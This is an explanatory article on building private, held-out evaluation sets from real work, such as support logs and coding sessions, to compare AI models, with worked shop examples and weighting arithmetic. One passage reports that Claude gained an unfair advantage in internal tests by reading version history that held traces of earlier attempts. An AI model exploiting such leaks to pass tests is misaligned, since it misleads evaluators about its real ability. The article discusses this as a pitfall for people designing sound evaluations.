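# Private and held-out evaluation sets for choosing AI models

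## Why engineering teams keep their own tests of AI models

A private evaluation set is a collection of tasks, with a way of grading the answers, that an organisation keeps to itself and uses to compare AI models. The tasks usually come from the organisation's own work, such as support requests, bug reports or contracts. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write text or code in reply to a request (the prompt). Anyone can look up published test results for these models, but engineering teams still build their own tests because the published ones use other people's tasks, and because those tasks or their answers may have been in the text the models learned from.

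### What choosing a model involves

A team that puts a language model into a product usually rents it from a developer and pays by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2, the AI company's top model for general use, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. On the same day, Meta released a small model, Muse Ember, at 10 cents and 50 cents for the same amounts. *You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model* (Alamo, 2026) puts the price gap at 80 times. A support conversation in which the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would cost 8 cents with Fable and a tenth of a cent with Ember.

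Prices also change. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*) and 20 percent less than OpenAI's rival model, GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). It also has an optional mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

Anthropic recommends that customers start most coding and office work with Claude Opus 5.5 rather than its most expensive model. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model matches the earlier Fable 5.1 "on most work" and costs 40 percent less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, on typical workloads. Both statements may well be true, but a buyer cannot tell from them whether its own work is part of "most work". Osmani's guide to the four Claude models then on general sale, *Which Claude model should you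 build with?* (2026), accordingly has a section headed "Measure on your own work".

The model is also only part of what the team will run. It works inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, gives it tools such as a database search, decides what background text it reads and limits what it may do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent (a model that works through a job in several steps using tools) always measures the model and the harness together. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing the results of published research. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991. With the faults corrected and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95 percent. Since both things changed at once,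 the result doesn't show how much the harness contributed, but it is a good reason to distrust any score reported without an explanation of how it was obtained.

### An online shop with two candidates

A hypothetical online shop wants an assistant to answer its customers. About 60 percent of their requests are about order status ("where is my parcel?"), 30 percent are for refunds, and 10 percent are disputes, such as a customer saying a parcel never came when the carrier has a signature for it. The assistant's harness contains the shop's policies, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that issues refunds up to a fixed amount, and a rule for handing a conversation to staff.

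The shop is choosing between two models. Model A costs 4 cents per request and model B costs 1 cent, so at 20,000 requests a month the shop would pay $800 for A or $200 for B. The engineers have 200 test tasks to find out whether A's answers are enough better to justify the difference. If they pick the tasks in proportion to traffic, 120 will be about order status, 60 about refunds and only 20 about disputes, where a bad answer probably does the most harm.

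Those 200 tasks form a private evaluation set. A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with scores that anyone can compare, often on a ranked leaderboard. One example is MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Another is SWE-bench Verified, which gives models real problem reports from popular Python projects and checks their repairs by running each project's tests.

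Every set needs a grader, which decides whether an answer is good. For a refund, the grader might be a short program that checks the shop's database to see whether the right sum went to the right customer. For the tone of a reply to an angry customer, it might be a person, or another language model with written criteria. The share of tasks that a model completes correctly is its solve rate, so a model that handles 150 of the 200 has a solve rate of 75 percent. That figure can hide poor results on one kind of task. For example, the model could get all 120 order-status questions right but fail 50 of the 80 refunds and disputes.

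Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers reach a model's training data or its tools. If the shop had posted its test questions and model replies on a public help page, and a developer had later trained a model on that page, the model might repeat the replies. Contamination through tools is easier to overlook. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the code's version history, which contained traces of earlier attempts at the same task.

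### Private and held out

A held-out set consists of tasks that the team has not used for any tuning, so the score on them estimates performance on new work. People often confuse it with a private set, whose tasks nobody outside the team has seen. A private set is no longer held out once the team has tuned on it, and a set can be held out even if its tasks are public.

Suppose the shop's engineers keep their 200 tasks on a server that no outsider can reach, and spend a month rewriting the assistant's instructions until model A does well on them. The tasks are still private, but they are no longer held out, because the engineers have fitted the instructions to them. The assistant will probably do worse with next month's customers than it did on the tasks. Now suppose the engineers take the retail tasks from τ-bench, a published benchmark in which one model plays the customer and another has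 to help, and run them once without having looked at them before. These tasks are held out for this team, but they are not private, and either model's developer may have trained on them.

| | The team has not tuned on the tasks | The team has tuned on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders have not seen the tasks** | 200 support requests in a locked file, which the engineers open once, at the end | The same 200 requests after a month of rewriting instructions to raise the score |
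| **Anyone can see the tasks** | A published retail benchmark that the engineers run once, without preparation | The same benchmark after the engineers have adjusted the assistant to it |

A contest run by the film company Netflix shows the difference between private and held-out data. From October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for the best method of predicting how its customers would rate films, and the contest ran for nearly three years. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and half to decide the winner. Both halves were private, because contestants never saw them. But contestants made 44,014 submissions and could use the leaderboard scores to guide their next attempts, so only the half saved for the end was still held out when the contest closed. Kaggle,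 which has organised hundreds of such competitions, uses the same design.

If a team tries enough settings of an AI system on the same test, one will eventually score well by chance. In *The reusable holdout*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2015) illustrates the problem with a borrowed cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will eventually show a link by chance. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, therefore tells students to use a separate development set as often as they like while making changes, and ideally to use the test data only once.

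### From the training split to language models

Held-out tests are decades older than language models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reduces machine-learning benchmarks to one trick: split the data in two, let people do anything they like with the training part, and rank the resulting models on the test part. Such benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and caught on in the late 1980s. An early example is TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading sentences aloud, first released in 1988 with the data already split. It came from a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the programme's manager wanted a measure of progress that would reassure sceptical funders. According to Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher quoted in *Datasets*, people who had first objected to being tested twice a year were soon evaluating themselves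 every hour.

When data is split into training and test sets, the examples in both must be independent random draws from the same source, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. Any regularity that helped the model in training then turns up just as often in the test, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on future examples from that source. The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold for examples from a different source.

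Statisticians added a second rule, which was to keep the test data locked away until the end. Machine-learning researchers ignored it, putting their test sets on the internet and reusing them thousands of times. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, by the textbook, they should have failed. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet, tests how well a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every other method on it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep-learning revolution from that result. Researchers went on competing over the same test images for years.

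In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked how much harm the reuse of test sets had done. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. All the models scored lower on the new images, by about as much as the field had improved in five years, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Hardt concludes that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, while the scores do not. An engineering team could therefore choose the best method from a public leaderboard and train it on its own data, without comparing the methods itself.

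Hardt gives several reasons why language models have upset this arrangement. They train on large parts of the internet, so an outsider can't know or control what a model met in training. A weaker model may come out ahead because its training data held more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them, but this suits researchers better than companies that pay for models by the token. A language model will also attempt almost any task, so public rankings merge many tests into one order, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first. The best models now also outperform the people who would grade them, and models used as graders tend to rate their own answers higher.

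Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, consider contamination the most serious of the problems. Every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They want evaluators to drop the old requirement that training and test data come from the same source, and to use tasks unlike anything the model has seen. They would also treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model, so the shop's 200 tasks would count as leaked after one run.

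An engineering team needs to know which model will best handle next month's requests, not which is better in general. Next month's requests will mostly resemble last month's, so tasks from the team's own records come from nearly the same source as the work ahead, which no public benchmark can offer. If those records have never left the team, they are also new to the models. *Datasets* describes public benchmarks as lying on a spectrum. A benchmark's ranking should hold for a team whose data it closely matches, but it is no guide when the two are very different, and between those ends is a large grey area that nobody understands well. A shop choosing a model to handle disputes could only guess where a coding benchmark falls on that spectrum.

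### What the team gets for its trouble

Having a set ready saves time when a new model arrives. Anthropic reports that teams without their own evaluations face weeks of testing at each release, while teams that have them can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. The claim is based on the experience of the company and its customers, not a measured comparison, and Anthropic profits when customers upgrade quickly. Release dates give it some support. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember both followed on November 9, so a team that needed two months to test Opus 5.5 would still have been testing it when the newer models arrived.

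A team's own tasks also make results easier to explain. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who run a public coding benchmark, see the overall score move by a few points and have no idea why. Mullen and Gunderman, both Google engineers, favour tests of particular behaviours. In the shop, one test might check whether the assistant confirms a customer's identity before it issues a refund. Writing tests like that forces a team to decide what it wants, which is sometimes the harder part. Descript, which makes video-editing software, settled on three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well.

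A private test set can also mislead its owner. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests asked for code in a single attempt, and the model had improved on longer, more complex jobs. Qodo saw the improvement only after it built a new set of tests. The shop would run the same risk if all 200 of its tasks ended after one reply while its real disputes went on for ten.

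Running the 200 tasks through both models is an offline test, which uses stored tasks and involves no customers. A shadow test runs a candidate on live requests without showing users its answers. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the outcomes.

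## Turning real work into evaluation tasks

The online shop's engineers have to create the 200 tasks before they can run them through models A and B. They have a month of support records, about 20,000 requests with the replies that staff wrote, but very few could be used in a test unchanged. One customer wrote only "still nothing??", with no order number. Another asked about a parcel that has since arrived, so a model that looks up the order today will find a different answer than the staff member did. A usable task needs the request, the shop's records as they were when the customer wrote, and a way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

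### From a log to a task

The engineers start by collecting requests from a period long enough to cover the business's usual busy and quiet spells. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) began with 20,000 anonymised records of people using coding agents in June and July 2026, drawn at random in about equal numbers from each day. Only 14,603 of them concerned code. With equal daily numbers, a shop would get too few requests from the week after a big sale, when parcels go missing, so it should probably draw at random from the whole month. The engineers should also remove names, addresses and card numbers before anyone copies the records to a test server.

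Next they sort the requests by type, because the choice of tasks depends on it. Shi and colleagues used 171 categories, covering the kind of task, the situation, the technical field and the user's role. The shop can use just order status, refunds and disputes, perhaps dividing disputes further. A language model can label the requests if people check a sample. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) found in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* that their classifier at the technology company T-Tech matched the consensus of human annotators in 90.6 to 99.6 percent of cases.

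A random sample of real requests keeps the mix right but includes many near-copies, because much business traffic comes from templates where only a name or number changes. T-Tech runs language models for more than 200 internal applications, and Tsymboi and colleagues compared ways of sampling from roughly 100,000 requests a month. They scored each sample on variety, meaning how much its prompts differed from one another, and on drift, meaning how far its mix of services departed from real traffic, with 0 meaning no drift. A random sample scored 0.653 for variety and 0.001 for drift. A method that kept adding the request least like those already chosen raised variety to 0.944, but it also raised drift to 0.683.

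The paper's own method blanks out the parts of each request that vary, groups requests whose remaining text nearly matches, and gives each group places in the sample in proportion to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as a group of 100, rather than a hundred times as many. This sample was the most varied, at 0.953. Its drift of 0.281 still leaves it far from the true mix of requests, but a team that knows the true mix can correct its totals afterwards.

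Then the engineers have to restore the context. For a coding task, this means the files and installed programs the user had at the start, and logs rarely include a full copy of either. Shi and colleagues had AI agents infer the missing pieces from the record of each session and remove whatever the session had created. To check the result, they replayed the original commands in the rebuilt environment and compared the output with the log. The average match was 0.9175 on a scale from 0 to 1, and human reviewers accepted 82.6 percent of the rebuilt workspaces. The shop's task is easier because it only needs a copy of its order database from the right moment.

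The records also contain the answer. If a staff member refunded the customer on 3 May and the test database shows that refund, a model can copy the right decision from the record, or conclude that nothing is left to do. The engineers therefore have to restore the order to its state when the customer wrote, and keep the staff member's reply out of the conversation.

They must then decide how to recognise a good answer for each remaining candidate, and for some they won't be able to. Test builders disagree about what to do with those. *RealClawBench* (2026) takes its tasks from developers' sessions with AI agents and keeps a task only if a program can check the result. Its filters cut 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks. The checking requirement removed only about a quarter of the cases that reached it, while an earlier quality filter had removed more than four in five. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built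 from scientists' requests to an AI agent, keeps requests that no program can check, which preserves the mix of work but leaves all the grading to judges. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) recommends that teams record such cases as gaps in coverage, because dropping them silently can make the test easier than the work. If the shop drops 15 disputes because nobody can agree who was right, it should at least record that they are missing.

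Finally, the engineers record versions. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, describe how Dropbox tests Dash, its workplace search assistant. Every test run records the exact version of the component that fetches documents, a fingerprint of the instructions, and the model. They were surprised by how many faults came from edits to the instructions rather than a change of model. The shop also needs to date its policies, because shortening its returns period from 30 days to 14 would change the right answer to some of its refund tasks.

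### The customer's own words

Tidying a real request can remove most of its difficulty, and engineers preparing test tasks will be tempted to do it. Suppose a customer writes "hi wheres my stuff, ordered tuesday" and an engineer changes it to "What is the delivery status of order 48213?" The original requires the assistant to work out which order the customer means, perhaps from three placed that week, or to ask. The tidy version supplies the order number, so a weak model may do as well on it as a strong one.

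In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) read all 132 prompts in a test set they had built at Meta from engineers' requests to an AI coding assistant. Most of the prompts had features that are rare in the public problem reports behind SWE-bench. Engineers used internal names without explaining them, referred to earlier code changes by number, or told the assistant to find an existing example and copy it. One complained that a search filter had stopped working and added, "you can check this file and make it working the same way". Public problem reports usually include the context a reader needs, because their authors are writing for strangers.

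Real requests also contain irrelevant material. A customer may paste in a whole email thread, or complain about last year's order before getting to this year's. The assistant will have to deal with such messages, so they belong in the test with the clutter left in.

The mix of task types matters as much as the wording. Shi and colleagues compared their coding requests with SWE-bench and found that SWE-bench concentrates on programming and bug fixing, while real users ask for a much wider range of work. A model that is very good at fixing bugs could top the public ranking and still be a poor choice for a team that mostly restructures old code.

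The phrasing should not favour one of the candidates either, which is easy to get wrong when a team already uses a model. Suppose the shop's instructions contain the line "NEVER offer a refund before checking the order" because an older model kept skipping this step. A newer model might take the line so literally that it refuses to discuss refunds at all. The comparison is fairer if the team puts similar effort into adjusting the instructions for each candidate, using separate development tasks. Users also adapt to the model they use. Jha and colleagues point out that their engineers' wording may reflect the particular assistant they were typing into, and nobody can edit that out afterwards.

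### How many tasks of each kind

A proportional draw would include only 20 disputes, so a single dispute would move a model's score on that group by five points. The engineers decide to take 80 order-status requests, 60 refunds and 60 disputes instead. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, which means dividing the work into groups and then choosing how many cases to draw from each. The following results are invented.

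| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Tasks | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 80 | 72 (90%) | 68 (85%) |
| Refunds | 30% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 45 (75%) |
| Disputes | 10% | 60 | 24 (40%) | 36 (60%) |
| **Raw total** | | 200 | 138 (69%) | 149 (74.5%) |
| **Weighted by traffic** | | | 79.0% | 79.5% |

On the raw totals B leads by 5.5 points. But disputes make up 30 percent of the test and only 10 percent of the work, so the raw totals overstate B's advantage. To correct this, the engineers multiply each solve rate by that group's share of traffic and add up the results. A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 79.0, and B scores 0.6 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 79.5. B now leads by only half a point, far too small a difference to establish with 200 tasks.

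Weighting by traffic treats every failure as equally bad, which is rarely true. Per 100 requests, A would fail on 6 order-status questions, 9 refunds and 6 disputes, and B would fail on 9, 7.5 and 4. Suppose a failed order-status reply costs the shop $1, because the customer writes again and a person answers, while a failed refund costs $5 and a failed dispute $30. Failures would then cost $231 per 100 requests with A and $166.50 with B. Over 20,000 requests a month, B's failures would cost $12,900 less than A's, far more than the $600 difference in the price of the models.

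Those prices are guesses, but the shop doesn't need exact ones. Choosing A over B avoids three order-status failures per 100 requests but causes 1.5 more refund failures and two more dispute failures. A is the better choice only if a failed order-status reply costs more than half as much as a failed refund plus two-thirds as much as a failed dispute. With refunds at $5 and disputes at $30, that threshold is $22.50, and few shops would put the cost of a wrong answer about a parcel that high. Most of B's advantage now comes from the 60 disputes, where it passed 12 more than A, so it was worth sampling more than 20 of them.

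### Meta's Harvest set

Support requests are short, and the shop owns all the records it needs. Coding tasks are harder to convert, but Meta built its set, Harvest, by carrying out the steps on a large scale with almost no manual work. Jha and colleagues published the method, a pipeline named REAP, in April 2026.

The researchers started with tens of thousands of code changes that Meta engineers had made with an AI assistant. The assistant logs when a developer accepts its code and merges it into the company's shared codebase, so each change can be traced to the conversation behind it. The researchers kept only changes that came from a single conversation with a single prompt, so each prompt had exactly one accepted solution. After all the filters, 132 tasks remained.

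Three filters apply to the prompts. The first removes any prompt that mentions its own solution, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because the model could use Meta's internal tools to look up that change and copy it. The second removes automatic messages, such as standard requests to summarise a conversation. The third uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort prompts into 17 types based on the first 4,000 characters of the developer's message. It keeps bug fixes, new features and restructuring, and removes requests for explanations, documentation or purely visual changes because program tests can't grade them.

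SWE-bench hides the solution by restoring the code to its state before the change. This fails at Meta, because the search services index only the latest code and many tools expire after 30 to 365 days. REAP instead takes the current code and undoes only the one change. Sometimes later work has built on the change and it can't be undone cleanly, so the task is lost. More tasks are lost this way as the code changes, so Meta has to keep rebuilding the set from recent work. Jha and colleagues also warn that a tool that displays the agent's local edits might show the reversal and so reveal the answer.

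Grading relies on fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the correct change and pass after it. Meta's build system suggests tests that a change is likely to affect, and a second classifier, also based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads them and keeps only those that depend on the changed code, not those that merely have a similar name. REAP then runs each remaining test three times on the code without the solution. The first two runs only warm up the system, since early runs often fail because the test machine isn't ready. The test counts if it fails on the third run and its log shows no known equipment fault.

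The researchers adopted this order after a mistake. At first they ran every suggested test once and checked relevance afterwards. Some tests failed because of timeouts or memory shortages and were mistaken for fail-to-pass tests, so a model could later "solve" the task by changing nothing. Checking relevance first gave 132 tasks instead of 108. The three-run rule is still flawed because only the last run counts. A test that fails at random one time in five would be wrongly accepted one time in five, unless Meta had already marked it as unreliable.

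To check the classifiers, two of the researchers labelled samples by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. They rejected 3 of 50 prompts that the prompt classifier had accepted as testable, and would have kept 10 of 50 that it had rejected, an overall agreement of 87 percent. Most of its mistakes therefore shrink the set without adding untestable prompts. The classifier for tests agreed with the final human verdict on 43 of 50 pairs, or 86 percent.

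Jha and colleagues compare these figures with how often the annotators agreed before discussion, 85 percent for prompts and 70 percent for tests, and conclude that the prompt classifier is about as reliable as a person. This slightly overstates its reliability. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final verdict has to match one of them, so on average each annotator would have matched the verdict on about 92 percent of prompts and 85 percent of tests. By this measure, the test classifier does as well as the annotators, but the prompt classifier does slightly worse.

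The finished set looks very different from the Python-only SWE-bench. The largest share of tasks is in Hack, a language that Meta developed from PHP, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a newsletter article about the work, puts Hack at 47.7 percent and Python at 18.9 percent. Restructuring code and adding features are the most common types of task, ahead of bug fixes, but no type makes up more than a quarter of the set. The median solution is 39 lines long, and the longest is 77,879.

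Jha and colleagues ran five models on the 132 tasks, three times each. Average solve rates ranged from 42.9 percent to 58.2 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 57.1 percent, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. The gap between the best and worst models is about 20 tasks, enough to matter to anyone considering a cheaper model. The gap among the top three is only one or two tasks, too small to choose on. The three used tools differently, though, with GPT-5.4 making 56 percent of its tool calls through the command line, while searches made up 37 percent of Gemini's. A company that restricts command-line access might therefore see a different ranking.

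The researchers used the same tasks to compare harnesses. An "advanced" harness with about three times as many tools consistently beat a basic one. They also tried adding files of developers' notes on coding conventions and other local knowledge. In the basic harness, these files raised the solve rate by 6.4 percentage points and made runs about 32 percent slower. In the advanced harness, they gave no benefit and could do slight harm, probably because its tools already supplied that information. Teams that use such files would benefit from retesting them after changing the harness.

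### When one request is not the whole job

Meta kept only one-prompt conversations so that each prompt contained the whole request. Few real jobs begin with a complete request. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built two test sets from developers' conversations with coding agents. In 87.6 percent of the tasks, some requirement came from a message after the first, and about 14 percent of the tasks spanned more than one session. A developer might describe a rough goal, accept the agent's plan in the third message, add a condition in the eighth, and drop one of the original requirements the next day. A test built from the opening message alone would fail a model for missing requirements that the developer added later.

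Lu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance and two Chinese research institutions, call their system SessionFarmer. It groups conversations and code changes into "work episodes", each with a single goal. For the public set, CropChat, they started with 5,851 recorded sessions and 13,406 checkpoints, which are snapshots taken as developers save their work to the project's history. Each checkpoint lists the conversations that were open at the time, including any unrelated to the code.

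SessionFarmer first joins neighbouring checkpoints that share a conversation and are at most 24 hours apart. A language model then reads each conversation beside the code changes and must cite specific messages or edits that led to them. SessionFarmer keeps a conversation only if the model links it to the changes all three times. Of 2,572 pairings of conversations and changes, 1,926 passed. The model then divides each group of checkpoints into episodes twice, and SessionFarmer keeps only the episodes that have the same start and end both times. This left 356 episodes, which further checks cut to 242 tasks from 61 projects.

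Two matching answers from one model show that the answer is stable, but it could still be wrong. ByteDance could check for correctness on its second set, CropEnterprise, which has 56 tasks from one of its own projects. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 of the tasks, two to a task. They accepted the boundaries of the episode in 94.6 percent of reviews and the choice of conversations in 96.4 percent. They accepted the written task in all 52 reviews that reached that step, and in 84.6 percent of those they called it an exact match for the work. These engineers are well placed to judge, since they know what they were trying to do. However, they were approving a finished description, which is easier than writing one and comparing, and nobody audited the public set in the same way.

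SessionFarmer differs most from Meta's method, REAP, in how it states the task. REAP gives the model being tested the developer's own words, while SessionFarmer has a language model write a new statement, on average 374 words long. The statement lists every requirement that still applied at the end of the episode and links each one to the messages behind it. Lu and colleagues wrote statements from different amounts of the record and checked them against a full list of requirements. For jobs that spanned several sessions, statements based on the opening message covered 26 percent of the list, those based on the first session covered 54 percent, and those based on the whole episode covered 75 percent.

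A clear list of requirements is not something a developer actually typed. It removes the guesswork that real users leave to the assistant, so the evaluation can't show whether a model asks sensible questions. The shop faces the same choice with its disputes, where a customer may not mention until the fifth message that a neighbour took the parcel. It could write out all the facts at the start, or have a model play the customer, as τ-bench does, and accept that the simulated customer may behave differently from run to run.

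Restoring the context took more than copying the code. In 179 of the 242 tasks, the developer or the agent had relied on at least one program that the project's own files didn't list, most often GitHub's command-line tool. And 57.9 percent of the original solutions changed no test files, so SessionFarmer had to write the tests, which it then corrected using deliberately broken solutions. The whole process took about 1.8 hours of computing per finished task, including the time spent on discarded candidates. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark written by people, reportedly took more than 40 hours of work per task.

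On CropChat, a model passed a task only if its code passed every hidden test and an AI judge found the code good enough to merge. Lu and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses. The best pairing, Kimi K3 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 39.3 percent of the time, and about a quarter of the tasks went unsolved in all 36 attempts. Kimi K3's pass rate fell to 30.9 percent in the Pi harness, while the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra barely changed between harnesses.

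Results varied more between harnesses on ByteDance's own code. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only model run on CropEnterprise, passed 20.8 percent of tasks in Codex, 17.3 percent in Pi and 15.5 percent in OpenCode, compared with 26.4, 26.0 and 25.2 percent on the public projects. Codex and OpenCode passed the tests equally often on the company's code, but the judge rejected more of the work done in OpenCode for ignoring the codebase's standards. The gap between the two is only about three of 56 tasks and may be luck. If it is real, a team that relied on public projects would have wrongly concluded that the harness hardly mattered.

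### Work that is missing from the logs

Every Harvest task comes from a request for which the developer accepted the assistant's code and merged it. Requests that the assistant failed at, and that the developer then finished by hand or gave up on, never became candidates. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their solve rates probably describe cleaner, better-specified work than Meta's engineers do overall. Inflated scores may be the smaller problem when choosing between models, because the missing tasks are the ones on which a new model could improve on the old one.

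Suppose an older assistant, rather than the staff, had handled the shop's requests and resolved 800 of every 1,000. Model A would solve 720 of those 800 and 70 of the 200 that the old assistant failed. Model B would solve 680 and 115. Over all 1,000 requests, A would solve 790 and B 795, the same 79.0 and 79.5 percent as before. If the engineers build their set only from resolved conversations, A scores 90 percent and B scores 85. A then looks clearly better, but only because the set leaves out the requests the old assistant failed, where B does better.

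SessionFarmer's public set has a similar bias. It includes only work that ended in saved code, and its filters dropped 919 sessions that weren't recorded in the format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The remaining tasks are therefore ones that people managed to finish with Claude Code. Lu and colleagues tested no Claude models, so this bias can't have helped the incumbent in their results, but a company comparing its current assistant with a rival would have to worry about it.

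The easiest remedy is to look for failures. For the shop, these are conversations that the assistant handed to staff, that customers rated badly, or that led the customer to write again the next day. At Dropbox, Kulkarni and colleagues searched for low-rated answers in live use and found problems that their artificial questions had often missed, including rare file formats, documents cut off because they were too long, and vague questions that led the model to make things up. Failures have no accepted solution, so somebody has to work out the right answer. Where staff took over the conversation, the evaluation can use their reply.

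An evaluation set should include the old assistant's failures in the proportion they occur in real work. If the set contains only those failures, the old assistant starts with a score of zero, and almost any replacement will look better. Some of that apparent improvement would come from run-to-run variation, since the old assistant might pass a few of the same tasks on a second try.

Even a collection of past failures is incomplete, because people stop asking an assistant for things it does badly. Work done without AI fills some of that gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes CodeProbe, a tool that builds tasks from a project's merged pull requests, which are changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The shop can draw tasks from its staff inbox in the same way. For office work that leaves few written records, *Screen2Bench*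 (2026) starts from screen recordings of people using a web application. An AI agent builds a copy of the application and turns the recorded jobs into tasks. Each task is described in a few sentences, as a supervisor might ask for it, without naming the buttons to press.

Real work doesn't come with a prompt. A pull request has a description, but its author wrote it for colleagues after doing the work, and it often reveals the solution. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* therefore advises teams to record what the developers knew when they started. Someone still has to invent the request, and the closer that person is to the real users, the better.

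Experts can also write tasks from scratch, as they did for the DeepSWE benchmark to avoid tasks that might have appeared in a model's training data. FrontierCode needed 40 hours per task, and no shop would write 200 tasks at that rate. But two experienced staff members could probably describe 20 awkward disputes in an afternoon, and those are the cases that the logs cover least and where mistakes do the most harm.

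Language models can generate as many tasks as needed. Dropbox supplemented its employees' real questions with questions and answers that a model generated from widely shared documents, covering tables, images and tutorials. For the shop, synthetic tasks make sense for situations that have rarely come up, such as a customer trying to claim a refund on a stranger's order. These tasks may be too easy, because a model playing an angry customer is likely to be more coherent than a real one. The shop should also report their results separately, because they have no share of traffic to use as a weight.

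A team can check such tasks by seeing whether they rank models in the same order as a test it already trusts. *EvalBuilder* (2026) gives an AI agent 16 hours to write about 50 tasks, shows it some models' scores on an established benchmark, and then compares how ten models rank on the new tasks with how they rank on the benchmark. The agent never sees the remaining models' scores, so it can't simply write tasks that reproduce the full ranking. The shop could do something similar by writing 50 synthetic disputes and running both models on them. If A does better on the synthetic disputes but B does better on the 60 real ones, the engineers should trust the real ones and rewrite the synthetic ones.

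## Grading answers with tests, labels and model judges

Running both models once on the shop's 200 tasks produces 400 replies, and the engineers have to mark each one good or bad. Some marks will be wrong. These errors usually make two models look more alike than they are, and occasionally put the worse one ahead.

### Choosing a grader for each task

Program tests suit tasks that leave a checkable result. For coding tasks, fail-to-pass tests like Meta's show only that the requested change works. The research group Epoch AI describes a second set, pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and should still pass afterward. These check that nothing else broke. The shop's refund script also needs a second check, to confirm that no other order changed.

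A reference label is a correct answer written in advance. It suits questions with one short answer, such as where a parcel is or whether a conversation should go to staff. Free text is harder to compare, because "arriving Thursday" and "with you on 9 May" may mean the same thing. Graders can mark a correct answer wrong because it doesn't match the label exactly, as one benchmark grader did when it rejected 96.12 because the label was 96.124991.

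In a dispute, such as when a customer denies signing for a parcel, two quite different replies can both be good, so the grader needs written criteria. For example, the criteria might say that the reply should reflect the carrier's record, avoid accusing the customer, and offer a next step that the policy allows. Staff can apply the criteria, or the engineers can give them to an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader.

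SessionFarmer, ByteDance's system for turning coding sessions into tasks, uses an LLM judge to score code on clarity, design and fit with the project. Each quality gets 0 for a fault serious enough to block merging, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for clearly good work. The judge scores every solution three times. To pass, a solution needs a median total of at least 3 out of 6, and no quality may get a 0 in more than one of the three rounds. Lu and colleagues also ran the judge on the developers' own solutions, and dropped the 34 of 309 tasks whose solutions failed. The shop could likewise run its judge on replies that its best staff wrote, and drop the test cases where those replies fail.

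At three minutes a reply, one person could grade both models' replies to the 60 disputes in six hours. The shop can spare the time once, but probably not after every change to the assistant's instructions, so a model judge becomes more useful for repeated grading.

### How grading errors shrink a lead

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *r* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The grader then reports

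measured rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

The first term counts the correct answers the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers it accepts. If *r* and *w* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *r* − *w*. With both error rates at 10 percent, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8 points.

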